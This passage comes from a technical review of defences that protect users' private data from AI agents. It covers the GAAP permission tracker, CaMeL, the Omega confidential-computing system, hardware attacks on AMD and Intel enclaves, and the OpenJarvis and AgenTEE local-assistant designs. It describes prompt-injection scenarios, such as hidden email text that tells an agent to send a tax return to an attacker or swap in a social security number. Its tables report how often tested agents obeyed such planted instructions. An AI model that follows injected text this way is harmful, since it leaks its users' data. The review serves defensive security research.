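The commercial products in the survey also handled lasting permissions awkwardly. In May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time and offered no way to give it in advance. Claude Cowork let a session keep its access to a folder for as long as the session existed, and Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it within the app.

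A stored permission in GAAP records who may have an item but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has asked for. GAAP does not separate them. Suppose a user lets a web forum have their home address for a private account page. Planted text could later make the agent post the address publicly on the same forum, and GAAP would allow it unless it was set up to treat public posts as a different party.

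### Annotations for each tool

The standard MCP description of a tool doesn't include who will receive the data. Someone has to add this information for GAAP in an annotation, a short file that also describes which data the tool may return.

For a mail tool, the annotation can define the outside party as the address in the `to` field. Annotations like this let GAAP ask the user for permission to share one file with one address, instead of all the user's files with everyone the mail service can reach. For a food-ordering tool, the annotation specifies that the response may include the dishes ordered but never the user's password. If a tool has no annotation, GAAP assumes the service may return anything it has received.

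Stanley and colleagues say an annotation takes minutes to write. They expect volunteers to build a public library of annotations that anyone can inspect, as with widely used open-source security software.

The guarantee depends on these files being correct. If an annotation names the wrong party, GAAP checks the wrong permission. The paper's example for the mail tool seems incomplete. It names only the recipient as the outside party, although the paper says earlier that the mail provider also receives the message.

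A tool may also send data to places its description does not mention. For example, Adam and colleagues built a tool with a hidden usage reporter for their tests. Their code analysis could help check annotations for tools that run on the user's computer, but the public cannot learn what a service does on its own servers by inspecting its annotation.

### The passport number in a later email

Suppose the check-in succeeds, and the user later asks the agent to get the confirmation from the airline and email it to a friend. The confirmation may include the user's passport number. GAAP can warn the user because it keeps a log of past disclosures:

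1. During the check-in, GAAP recorded that the airline received the user's date of birth and passport number.
2. The new plan fetches the confirmation. GAAP looks up everything it has sent to the airline before, leaves out any items that the annotations say the airline never returns, and adds the remaining labels to the confirmation.
3. The plan passes the confirmation to the mail tool. The permissions database allows the airline to have the passport number but has no entry for the friend.
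4. GAAP asks the user whether the friend may receive the passport number.

Without the log, GAAP would prompt the user only about sharing the confirmation, and the user would have to realise that it might contain the passport number. The log also covers files, so if the agent writes the user's social security number to a file, any later task that reads the file inherits the number's label.

The labels show only what the confirmation might contain, so GAAP may ask the user about a passport number that isn't there. A service that has received many items will cause many such questions unless its annotations are precise. The log also omits anything the user typed into the airline's website without GAAP, such as a passport number. GAAP would then still ask about the confirmation but couldn't mention that number.

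Users can also read the log to see who has received what. This should be useful after a mistake, since *Let the Agent Do It?* found that people care about being able to work out what happened. But the log can grow without limit, and Stanley and colleagues have not yet added a way to shorten it.

### How GAAP differs from CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL also tracks private data through a plan written by a model. The model writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python before it sees any tool results. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that this form of Python still has features that make programs hard to analyse and suggests a purpose-built language, which is the approach GAAP takes.

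According to Stanley and colleagues, CaMeL's developers write its disclosure policies in advance, and a user's answers do not change them. CaMeL tracks data through only one program, so if a user checked in earlier and now asks to email the confirmation, it would have no record of the check-in. It also does not let the model revise its plan after seeing a result. Li and colleagues say this is why CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks.

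Unlike GAAP, CaMeL prevents planted text from adding a step to its plan. But this protection requires the prompt and the planning model to be trustworthy, and GAAP does not require either to be.

### Seven attacks on twenty tasks

Stanley and colleagues built a test suite of 20 tasks, with 48 tools from 10 MCP servers. The tasks include ordering food, filling in part of a tax form, and using lab results to assess the risks of a hip replacement. All the agents in the privacy test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers ran seven attacks on every task, though not every attack could work on every task.

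| Attack | What the planted text tells the agent to do | Where the text is | Tasks it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False error | Send a list of all files to an outside address to fix the file tool | A file | 11 |
| Fake conversation | Send a file called "important_plan" to an outside address | A file | 11 |
| Promotion | Send the username to an outside address to get a discount | A list of coupons | 2 |
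| Choice of tool | Call different tools depending on whether the user has diabetes | A file | 11 |
| SSN leak | Start every email with the user's social security number | The earlier chat | 9 |
| Phone leak | Add the user's phone number to every tool call | The earlier chat | 18 |
| SSN swap | Use the social security number whenever a task needs the phone number | The earlier chat | 2 |

None of the seven attacks succeeded against GAAP. All of them succeeded on some tasks against an agent with no added protection. Five succeeded on some tasks against Conseca, and five did against an agent supervised by a judge model, which reads the whole context and allows or denies each call.

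The judge model and Conseca had trouble with the choice-of-tool and SSN-swap attacks because these hide private data in calls that look like part of the task. GAAP can stop the SSN swap because the social security number keeps its label from the database however the plan uses it, so permission to share a phone number with someone doesn't cover it.

The researchers designed both GAAP and the attacks, so the comparison favours GAAP. Three of the attacks put malicious text in the earlier chat, which GAAP was designed to handle and Conseca was not. Conseca's failures against some attacks planted in files are a fairer criticism. For the test, the researchers added an option for Conseca to put questions to the user. One of GAAP's developers, Lillian Tsai, also created Conseca, so the team should have known how to run it properly.

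The test was also fairly small. The researchers estimated that only 64 of the 140 combinations of task and attack could have worked. None of the attacks exploited a wrong annotation or tried to trick the user into approving a disclosure. The researchers set most permissions in advance and answered the remaining questions themselves, so the result reflects a user who knows exactly what to refuse. GAAP's design is a better reason for confidence than the test, because its permission checks don't depend on how an attack is worded.

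### Utility, time and money

GAAP completed two fewer tasks than the unprotected agent on the researchers' own suite. Conseca completed as many as the unprotected agent, and the judge model completed one fewer. On AgentDojo, GAAP and the unprotected agent did about equally well, but on AgentDyn, GAAP's utility was about 10% lower.

The researchers ran AgentDojo and AgentDyn as if the user approved every disclosure. The results therefore show how well the agent works with GAAP's plans, but not how many tasks would fail if a user refused some requests. The researchers' own suite did enforce permissions, and no task failed because of overtainting. That is encouraging, but the suite had only 20 tasks, and the researchers chose the permissions themselves.

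The AgentDyn result is still good for a system that makes the model plan ahead. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks and Progent only 6.7%. GAAP was tested with a much newer model and had no refusals to deal with, so the results aren't directly comparable. GAAP's comparison with CaMeL on AgentDojo isn't direct either. CaMeL did worse, but the researchers ran it with the older GPT-5 because CaMeL's utility dropped sharply with GPT-5.6 Sol.

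Some failures occurred because the model had to write instructions for later steps before it had seen the relevant results. In one task, the plan had the quarantined model find the most recent email about resetting a password. That email came from an unsafe address, and the plan used it without any check. In another task, the plan prohibited repeating a purchase under any circumstances. The shop then asked for a one-time code and another attempt, so the agent never finished the purchase.

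Stanley and colleagues also tested a version of GAAP whose plans used ordinary Python. It completed slightly fewer tasks than GAAP, took about twice as long and cost more.

The table compares GAAP with the unprotected agent on AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, which contain 157 tasks.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost for all tasks | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average model cost per task | $0.18 | $0.51 |
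| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

The delay would probably bother users more than the cost. Three minutes is acceptable for a background errand, but slow for someone waiting for a chat reply. Much of the extra cost comes from text the model writes for branches that never run. GAAP's model generated 9.6 times as much output as the unprotected agent's. The researchers suggest using a more compact language, or writing each part of the plan only when the agent needs it.

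### Questions for the user

Stanley and colleagues counted how often GAAP interrupts its user across their 20 tasks and 80 variations generated by a language model. GAAP needed 1.5 questions per task when it stored permissions, and about half of these concerned sharing data with the model's provider. It needed 3.8 per task when it did not store permissions. One early task required 57 questions without stored permissions and seven with them.

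Conseca asked only 0.2 questions per task, but it often decided by itself that a disclosure was safe. GAAP asks about every new combination of item and party, so fewer questions would mean either broader permissions or less protection.

The test probably makes stored permissions look more useful than they would be in practice, because 80 of the 100 tasks were variations of the other 20, whereas real users write to new people and open new files. At the measured rate, someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day would answer about 30 questions, although the rate should fall for tasks they repeat.

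GAAP enforces whatever the user answers, so a careless "yes" permits the disclosure. Approval fatigue is therefore a serious problem for GAAP, as it is for Claude Code. A careless answer can also do lasting harm, because GAAP saves it and won't ask again about that item and party.

Even attentive people find these decisions hard. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what data a fictional assistant could share in various situations. Participants often granted too much or too little. Their preferences were fairly consistent, though, and a model that learned from earlier answers predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

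Stanley and colleagues mention that a personalised model of this kind could answer some of GAAP's questions. At that accuracy, it would get about one decision in seven wrong, and GAAP would lose its guarantee. It might be safer to have the model flag stored permissions for the user to review.

### The mail request under GAAP

Given the request "read today's mail and send Alice the report she asked for", GAAP first asks the user whether the model's provider may receive today's mail. The quarantined model needs this permission to identify which report Alice wants. The plan then looks up Alice's address in the private-data store, reads the report and prepares to send it.

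At this point, GAAP prompts the user to decide whether Alice may receive the report. It would probably also prompt the user to decide whether she may receive today's mail. The file name came from the mail, so the report carries the mail's label as well as its own. Most users would find the second prompt puzzling, because the message contains none of their mail.

In variant A, the hidden text can't add a step to this plan. But if the plan sends the mail back to the main model for replanning, the model could follow the hidden instruction and write a new plan that sends out the tax return. GAAP would then ask the user whether the outside address may receive the tax return. Because the question includes both the file and the recipient, an attentive user has a good chance of stopping the attack. The same is true if the hidden text makes the quarantined model choose the wrong file, since GAAP would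 ask whether Alice may receive the tax return.

In variant B, the false notice has no effect if the plan takes Alice's address from the private-data store. If the plan takes the address from the mail, GAAP prompts the user to decide whether the attacker's address may receive the report. As with PFI's alerts, Alice's real address could trigger the same prompt, so the user has to notice that the attacker's address is unfamiliar. If they approve it without choosing "just once", that address can keep receiving the report.

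GAAP does not protect against an attack that discloses nothing. Suppose the hidden text tells the agent to delete all the user's mail. GAAP would allow this, because the deletion requests go only to the mail service, which already has the messages and which the user has probably approved. GAAP would also let the agent pay a false invoice if the user had allowed the bank to receive the payment details.

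Stanley and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects integrity, such as FIDES. FIDES could refuse a deletion or payment that resulted from untrusted text, while GAAP tracked the user's private items from one task to the next. The researchers have not tested this combination, and it would again require labeling which data is trusted.

GAAP's protection against the model's provider also depends on where GAAP runs. If it runs on the user's own computer, private values stay there until the user allows GAAP to share them. If the provider hosts both the agent and GAAP, GAAP can still stop planted text from making the agent send data to strangers, but the provider controls the machine that holds the private-data store.

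## Omega, which runs cloud agents in encrypted virtual machines

Whoever runs a server can normally read everything in its memory. With a hosted assistant, that includes the user's mail, the text in the model's context and the credentials for the user's accounts. Encrypting the disk and the network connection doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary processor needs the data unencrypted while it works. Sandboxes and policy engines don't prevent it either. They are software, and anyone who controls the layer beneath them can silently bypass them, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. The attacker could be a dishonest cloud company, one of its employees, or an intruder who has taken over the host.

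One answer is to compute on data that stays encrypted, as He and colleagues proposed for sums and string operations. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown for large language models at a factor of 100 to 10,000, which makes this approach too slow for an assistant that people talk to.

Confidential computing uses the processor to protect memory and computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the machine's operator and operating system cannot read or alter. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, December 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one CVM and checks their tool calls.

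### Keeping the host out

Omega uses servers with AMD processors and a feature called SEV-SNP (Intel's equivalent is TDX). On an ordinary server, the hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart but can read all their memory. With SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each confidential machine's memory, so the hypervisor can read only scrambled data.

The processor also keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it, because encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting memory or restoring an old copy. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a web page by researchers who have attacked this system, encryption provides confidentiality and the table protects integrity.

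These protections are useless if the operator can start a different program in the protected machine and have the user send data to that. Remote attestation is meant to prevent this. When the machine starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip measures the software it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The security processor can then sign a report that contains the measurement. In Omega, the user's device goes through this exchange before it sends any private data:

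1. The device sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. Omega creates a temporary pair of keys inside the confidential machine, one public and one private. It asks the security processor for a report that includes the nonce, a hash of the public key and a hash of a similar report from the graphics processor (GPU).
3. Omega returns both reports, the public key and the measurements of the software that loaded later in the start-up.
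4. The device checks that the signatures come from genuine hardware, that the firmware is acceptable, and that the measurements match the software it expects. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the hash matches the public key it received.
5. If everything matches, the device creates its own pair of keys. Both sides use them to compute a shared secret, which encrypts the user's requests from then on.

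The last step is a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, the device picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ, while Omega picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*ᵇ, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Both sides can then compute *g*ᵃᵇ. The operator can see *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ but cannot feasibly compute *g*ᵃᵇ from them.

The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The hash of the public key prevents the operator from forwarding a genuine report but substituting its own key, which would let it read everything the device sends.

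### Who has examined the code

A matching measurement shows only that the server runs a particular piece of software. Someone still has to establish that this software treats the user's data properly. Forough and colleagues similarly argue that attestation evidence is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it. Few users can inspect a server's code, so in practice they depend on other people having done so.

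Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some requests from iPhones and Macs on Apple's servers, lets outsiders do part of this work. When Apple announced the system in June 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build and to record each build in a public log that Apple could add to but not secretly rewrite. A user's device sends a request only to servers that attest to running software in the log. Researchers can download the images and look for ways a server could keep or expose data.

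Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips, and the user's device verifies the protected environment through attestation before connecting to it. Google had the security firm NCC Group review the system.

Both companies introduced these services to let people get answers from a large model without exposing the data in their requests. Apple also promised that its servers would keep none of that data after answering. An assistant that watches a mailbox for days has to store credentials and memories somewhere, so these promises don't automatically apply to it. Inspecting a server's software also can't show that the model on it will ignore hidden text in an email.

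Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. These figures cover all uses, most of which probably don't involve agents. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that protects an agent from end to end.

### Eighteen seconds to start one agent

The obvious design gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues found that one such machine took about 18 seconds to start, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine. AMD's hardware also supports only about 500 confidential machines per host. Attestation, which checks each component, takes 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent's own code.

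The delays add up on a busy service. Bodea and colleagues simulated 64 servers handling about a million requests for 10,000 agents, using the timing of real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud. When each agent had its own confidential machine, the median request waited 1.8 seconds to be scheduled. The slowest 1% waited at least 38 seconds, 22.5 times as long as with containers.

Omega therefore puts many agents in one confidential machine. The agents may belong to people who don't trust one another, and the hardware protection around the machine doesn't separate the programs inside it. Omega separates the agents with another AMD feature, which divides a confidential machine into privilege levels. Code at one level cannot access memory that a more privileged level has reserved.

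| Level | What runs there | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the most privileged | Trusted monitor | Measures the software as it starts and sets up the other levels |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, controls storage and the GPU, enforces policies and keeps the log |
| 2 | The agents and the language model | Do the work the user asked for |

Each agent has its own memory space and no direct access to the network or storage. It has to send a request to level 1 to call a tool, use the model or save a memory. The orchestrator also prevents the agents from accessing the model's weights.

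The agent's long-term memory needs extra protection because it sits on a disk that the cloud operator controls. Omega encrypts each entry, so the operator cannot read it or change it unnoticed. The operator could still restore an older copy of the disk, whose encrypted entries are also valid, and the agent would act on outdated memories. To detect this, Omega numbers the entries with a counter that only goes up.

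Running several agents in one virtual machine saves a great deal of memory and time, but it enlarges the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. In Omega's prototype, this base includes a platform built on Linux and an orchestrator written in Python. A flaw there could expose every agent in the machine, whereas it might expose only one if each agent had its own machine.

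### Protecting the model on the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, but a CVM protects only the CPU's memory. If the agent sent a prompt to an ordinary GPU, the hypervisor could read any of the user's mail in the prompt. Omega therefore uses NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with a confidential mode. The CVM and the GPU authenticate each other with certificates rooted in the hardware, agree on keys and encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU rejects requests from the host outside this connection.

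Omega protects the mail, the prompt and the model's answer while it handles them, but not data that a tool call sends out of the virtual machine. The company that runs the mailbox can still read the mail in it. If that company also runs the cloud server, encrypting the agent's memory hides little of the user's mail from the company, though it may hide what the user asked the assistant to do.

### Measuring only what has changed

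Omega measures the platform when it starts and the agent, model and standing policy the first time someone uses them. It stores these measurements in protected memory. For each later task, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. It then combines the new measurements with the stored ones in a signed report. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

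The user receives the report with the answer. The report links the answer to a specific request, model, agent and policy, so it would reveal, for example, whether the provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In the model, an attacker can read, change and drop any network message. Tamarin confirmed that if the user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega instance computed the result and the attacker has not learned the request or the answer. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, and it does not cover the code that implements the protocol.

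### An attested agent can still send the tax return

Suppose the assistant runs on Omega and the user writes "read today's mail and send Alice the report she asked for". The user's device checks the reports from the processor and the GPU, finds that everything matches, and sends the request.

The agent then opens the day's mail, which includes the stranger's message with the hidden instruction from variant A. The agent's code and the model's weights still have the expected measurements, because an email is data and not part of the installed software. If the model follows the instruction, it generates a call to send the tax return to the attacker, and the encrypted connection protects the tax return on its way to the mail service. The signed report at the end would correctly identify the agent and model that did this.

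Attestation shows which code is running, but that code can still leak data by acting on a malicious email. To prevent this, Omega has to refuse the tool call that would leak the data.

Its policy engine runs in the orchestrator, where the agent can neither change nor inspect it. Like IronCurtain's, it checks each call against rules about tools and their arguments. It also checks messages between agents. Omega translates the rules into the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine. For the mail request, the rule for sending might look like this in slightly simplified form:

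```
email_allowlist := ["alice@work.example"]
file_allowlist  := ["~/Reports/quarterly.pdf"]

allow :- functionIs("send_email")
         ∧ isInList(argVal("to"), email_allowlist)
         ∧ isInList(argVal("attachment"), file_allowlist)
         ∧ le(numCalls("send_email"), 1)
```

The last line limits the agent to one message. A rule can also include `userAllows`, which asks the user to approve the call. In variant A, the attacker's address and the tax return are both missing from the lists, so Omega returns an error to the agent and sends nothing.

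Variant B again depends on where the listed address came from. Omega's design helps a little, because the agent's developer writes a policy with blanks, and the user's device fills them in and submits the policy with the request before the agent has read any mail. But the published policy language has no way to require that an address come from a trusted source, so if the developer leaves the recipient open, an attacker can choose it.

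Omega also logs the agent's actions and the policy engine's decisions, and later changes to the log can be detected. The user receives the relevant part of the log with the result. The log could help show that the agent sent the report to the wrong address and identify the policy that allowed it.

### Seventeen attacks on MCP, and five on Omega

Bodea and colleagues tested the policy engine with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a benchmark for assistants that use MCP. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, sort 17 types of attack by where they strike:

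- **Client.** Text in the prompt makes the model call the wrong tool.
- **Protocol.** Someone intercepts or redirects the traffic between the assistant and a tool.
- **Server.** A tool is malicious or has a flaw, or its description contains hidden instructions.
- **Host.** The software around the model has a bug or unsafe settings.

In the February 2026 version, each attack was run 15 times against Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the programming assistant Cursor. Prompt injection never succeeded against Claude Desktop and always succeeded against Cursor. The main protocol and host attacks worked on all three, so a model that resists prompt injection does not make the connections around it safe. Two protective add-ons, tested on 11 of the attacks, succeeded less than 30% of the time on average.

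Omega's tests used the benchmark's framework, but Bodea and colleagues wrote most of the attacks themselves. They left out several types, such as malicious tool descriptions, which they say attestation already prevents. Attestation can detect that someone has changed a tool since its registration, but if the tool was malicious from the start, like many of the skills on ClawHub, its measurement will still match. The operator of an outside tool also has to support attestation, which an ordinary mail service may not do.

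The researchers put a malicious instruction into the context of an agent using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They tested five attack types with 20 user requests each and ran the whole set ten times with simulated tools. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent made the harmful call.

| Planted instruction | Omega's policy | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a file of API keys to an outside address | Allow only listed addresses or files | 99.5% | 0% |
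| Buy two guitars when the user asked for one | Limit the number of purchases | 90% | 0% |
| Read a forbidden file first | Allow only listed files | 100% | 0% |
| Show the user's credentials | Leave that tool off the allowed list | 99.5% | 0% |
| Add 1,000 to the amount of a transfer | Ask the user | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The zeros show that the engine enforces its rules, but Bodea and colleagues wrote each policy knowing which attack it had to stop. The last row is closest to variant B, because the planted text changes one value in an action the user wanted. Omega has no rule of its own for that case and leaves it to the user. A user who asked to transfer $125 is more likely to notice $1,125 than a wrong address for Alice.

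The tests also measured utility, the share of requests that led to the correct tool call. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 99% in a clean context, 71.2% with the malicious instruction and 81% with both the instruction and the policy. The policy helps because the error message gives the model a chance to try again, but the attacker still disrupted nearly a fifth of the requests. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the three figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%, so that model rarely went on to make the correct call after the policy blocked the harmful one.

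Bodea and colleagues do not report utility when the policy is on and there is no attack. That figure would show how often the rules interfere with ordinary work, which may matter as much for a personal assistant as the attacks do.

### What Omega costs, and what the prototype lacked

Bodea and colleagues tested Omega's speed on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, using a small Llama model. Each step of a task took on average 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, although they write in their introduction that Omega matches the performance of deployments without confidential computing. Omega was 5–20% faster per step than a setup that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine. These times exclude the time spent computing attestation measurements.

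That overhead is small compared with GAAP's, which made tasks take more than six times as long. Checking a tool call against a policy took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to generate the call. Omega's largest gains are in starting agents and fitting many on a server. A new agent starts in roughly a tenth of a second, about 180 times faster than a confidential virtual machine, and a group of agents needs about a tenth of the memory.

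The tested prototype did not include the privilege levels or the measured start-up, so the agents, policy engine and platform ran without the hardware separation that is central to the design. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds, counted how often agents would need one, and estimated an overhead of no more than 0.03%. The speed estimate is plausible, but nobody has shown in a working version of Omega that the separation keeps a malicious agent away from the policy engine or from another user's agent.

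### Attacks on the hardware

Omega assumes that the confidential hardware works correctly, and it explicitly excludes physical attacks, denial of service, and side channels, which reveal data through signals such as timing or power use. Excluding denial of service is reasonable, since a cloud operator can always switch off the server. The other two exclusions are harder to accept, because Omega is meant to guard against the operator, which has physical access to the machine.

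In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on recent Intel and AMD servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), they built a device from ordinary electronic parts for under $1,000 that observes all traffic between the processor and its memory. They recovered cryptographic keys from fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, they could also defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and run AI workloads without protection.

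A stolen signing key is worse than one compromised server. Someone with the key could produce valid-looking reports for a machine with no protection, and a user's device that accepts any genuine AMD signature couldn't tell where that machine is or who can open it.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel does not plan one either, according to SC Media. In December 2025, however, AMD released fixes for another attack that needed physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. It released them as an additional layer of defence, while maintaining that the attack was out of scope.

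Physical attacks have continued. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported in September on an attack that uses control of the server and a device on the memory connection to feed old encrypted data back to the processor. It works on Intel's systems as well as AMD's.

Other attacks need no physical access, only control of the host's software, and confidential computing is supposed to withstand them. In one, a hypervisor could change a hidden processor setting and corrupt a protected virtual machine while it ran. AMD released mitigations and, in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, attributed the problem to inadequate access controls. Another attack, Fabricked, interfered with how the processor directs memory traffic during startup. Tom's Hardware reported that it succeeded every time and let a malicious host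 read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

Mior, an attack by some of the same researchers, achieved a similar result by a different method. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the team, at ETH Zurich, left part of the table of memory owners unset during start-up, which let them read and change a confidential machine's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. For Omega, that would defeat the device's check in step 4, because the measurements would match software that wasn't running.

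The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and of the server's BIOS, the firmware that starts it. This is hard for an outside intruder to get but not for a cloud operator, and the researchers note that AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted. They tested one server with one of AMD's newest processors. They think two older generations may be affected but could not check.

*SKYFALL*, published in the same week of November 2026, describes a way for privileged software to recover data from inside a processor by exploiting what the processor leaves behind when a confidential machine fails to start. The researchers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had altered to make the key easier to catch.

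AMD lists fixes dated 12 August for both attacks. It planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, which cloud companies then have to install. An attestation report includes the firmware version, so a user's device can refuse servers that have not been updated. This check protects only against flaws that AMD has fixed.

AMD gives side channels less attention. In reply to *SNPeek*, a toolkit for measuring how much a confidential machine leaks to its host, the company said the techniques were already known. For a weakness involving power measurements, AMD pointed to a setting that blocks the hypervisor's access to them. It also advised developers to write code whose timing and power use do not depend on secrets. This is standard practice for encryption software but much harder for a language model, which generates its answer word by word. Forough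 and colleagues list leakage from this process as an open problem.

Someone with enough skill and access to the right server may still be able to use these attacks to break into a confidential machine. It is still no less secure than an ordinary machine, whose operator can read its memory without attacking anything. For most people's mail, a stranger who knows the user's address is a more likely threat than a large cloud company's staff, and the encryption doesn't protect against the stranger.

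## AgenTEE, which isolates an assistant on the user's own device

If the model and the harness both run on the user's own computer or phone, no cloud operator can read what they process. OpenClaw's harness runs on the owner's machine, but it normally sends the model's context, including any mail in it, to a cloud company.

Running everything locally still leaves several ways to attack the assistant. Another app on the device may try to read the assistant's files. Malware that takes over the operating system can read the memory of any ordinary program. A stranger's email reaches a local model as easily as a hosted one. The mail provider also still has its own copy of the mailbox.

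### OpenJarvis, a local assistant without special hardware

*Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2026) describes OpenJarvis, an open-source assistant that runs on ordinary computers. In normal use, the language model and the agent's state and memory stay on the device. OpenJarvis can fetch data from more than 25 sources, including Gmail and Slack, and exchange messages through more than 32 platforms. Data leaves the device when the agent uses one of these services or when a tool calls an outside service such as a search engine.

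Tuning the assistant can also send data off the device. In this optional step, a large cloud model reads records of past tasks and suggests changes to the prompts, tool descriptions and other settings. OpenJarvis first removes personal details and credentials from the records. By default, it also leaves out records from connectors marked as sensitive. To avoid the cloud entirely, a user can have a larger local model do the tuning.

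Tuning matters because small models do badly in software designed for large ones. When the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw, the score on PinchBench, a set of 23 typical assistant tasks, fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. Qwen scored 88.4% in OpenJarvis with settings adapted to it. On GAIA, which requires web research and longer reasoning, Opus scored 58.0% in OpenClaw, while Qwen scored 19.2% in OpenClaw and 41.5% in OpenJarvis.

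The best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for Opus 4.6. It is local only in a loose sense, because the paper's example configuration for this model uses an H100, the same kind of data-centre GPU that Omega uses. The paper's example for a consumer's Mac Mini uses a much smaller model.

OpenJarvis has several protections at the point where tools connect to the outside:

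- It scans outgoing queries for personal data and credentials.
- It screens tool results for malicious instructions before the model receives them.
- It checks web addresses in tool calls against an approved list.
- It runs code in containers with limited access to files and the network.

The OpenJarvis component that scans the model's input and output only warns by default, according to *guardrails*, a page of the project's documentation. A separate check on text leaving the device can remove the sensitive parts, stop the transfer, or give a warning and let the original text through. OpenJarvis also keeps a local log of its findings, which may itself contain private details because each entry includes a short preview of the scanned text.

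Saad-Falcon and colleagues concede that these safeguards are not foolproof, and none of their eight benchmarks measures resistance to prompt injection. A small local model may be easier to manipulate than the cloud model it replaces. In Omega's tests, for instance, a malicious instruction disrupted a smaller DeepSeek model far more than it disrupted GPT-OSS-120B.

With the mail request, OpenJarvis could stop variant A if it recognised the hidden instruction or blocked the tax return. Variant B would again be harder to catch, and the quarterly report may contain no personal data for the scanner to find. Keeping the model on the device doesn't help against either attack, since the user wants the assistant to send a file out.

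### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

OpenJarvis also has no protection against a compromised operating system. Many phones have a TEE called TrustZone, but manufacturers mostly use it for their own small services, such as face recognition and copy protection. TrustZone has a fixed share of the device's memory, so it is poorly suited to running a language model.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a newer design for both personal devices and servers. It lets the owner of a device run whole confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. As *RealmEye* (2026) explains, CCA divides the system into four isolated "worlds":

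- **Normal world:** the ordinary operating system, its apps and the hypervisor.
- **Secure world:** the services that use TrustZone.
- **Realm world:** the confidential virtual machines.
- **Root world:** the firmware that switches the processor between the other worlds.

The hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time to the realms, but it cannot read their contents. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor checks everything the hypervisor does to a realm. The monitor has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, so the trusted computing base is much smaller than it would be if it included the hypervisor.

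CCA does not guarantee that a realm will run. *Sharing is caring* (2026) points out that the normal world controls when each realm gets processor time. Malware in the operating system could therefore stop or delay the assistant, though it could not read the assistant's memory.

Like AMD's protection, CCA alone does not cover the memory of a separate GPU. Forough and colleagues mention research prototypes that connect realms to accelerators on the same device, but the gap seriously limits language models, which run slowly on a CPU.

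### Separate realms for the agent, the model and the apps

AgenTEE uses CCA to run an assistant whose parts come from companies that don't trust one another. One company might supply the model, another the agent's code, and a bank or travel agency the apps it uses. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, put each of these in a separate realm. The system starts like this:

1. The device creates each realm from a publicly available software image.
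2. Each realm opens an encrypted connection to the company that owns its component and presents an attestation report signed by the Realm Management Monitor.
3. The company checks the report and sends the private parts, such as the model's weights, the agent's standing instructions or an app's credentials.
4. The realms attest to one another. Once these checks succeed, they exchange data through shared memory that the operating system and hypervisor cannot access.
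5. The agent's realm signals that it is ready. An ordinary app in the normal world then passes on the user's requests.

The shared memory comes from CAEC, an earlier design by some of the same researchers. AgenTEE adds a short Python program that divides this memory into channels, each carrying messages in one direction at a time.

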